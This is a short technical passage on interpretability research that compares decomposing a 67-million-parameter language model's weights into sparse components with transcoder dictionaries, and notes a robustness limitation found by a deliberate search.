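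Decomposing the weights instead of the activations may give a more stable count. Bushnaq and colleagues extended the method of *Interpretability in Parameter Space* to a language model with about 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple components, only some of which matter on any one input. Training kept about 6,500 to 7,000 components in use, whether they allowed half as many as in their main run or four times as many. In transcoders for the same model, the number of active latents grew with dictionary size.

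Shi and colleagues report that the method trains the model to work when any combination of supposedly unimportant components is missing. This discourages splitting, because narrow components would distort the output when only some of them remained. The model does not fully meet this requirement, since a deliberate search still found combinations of unimportant components whose removal drastically changed its output. The components are also pieces of the language model's existing weights, so they are not neurons of a larger network.
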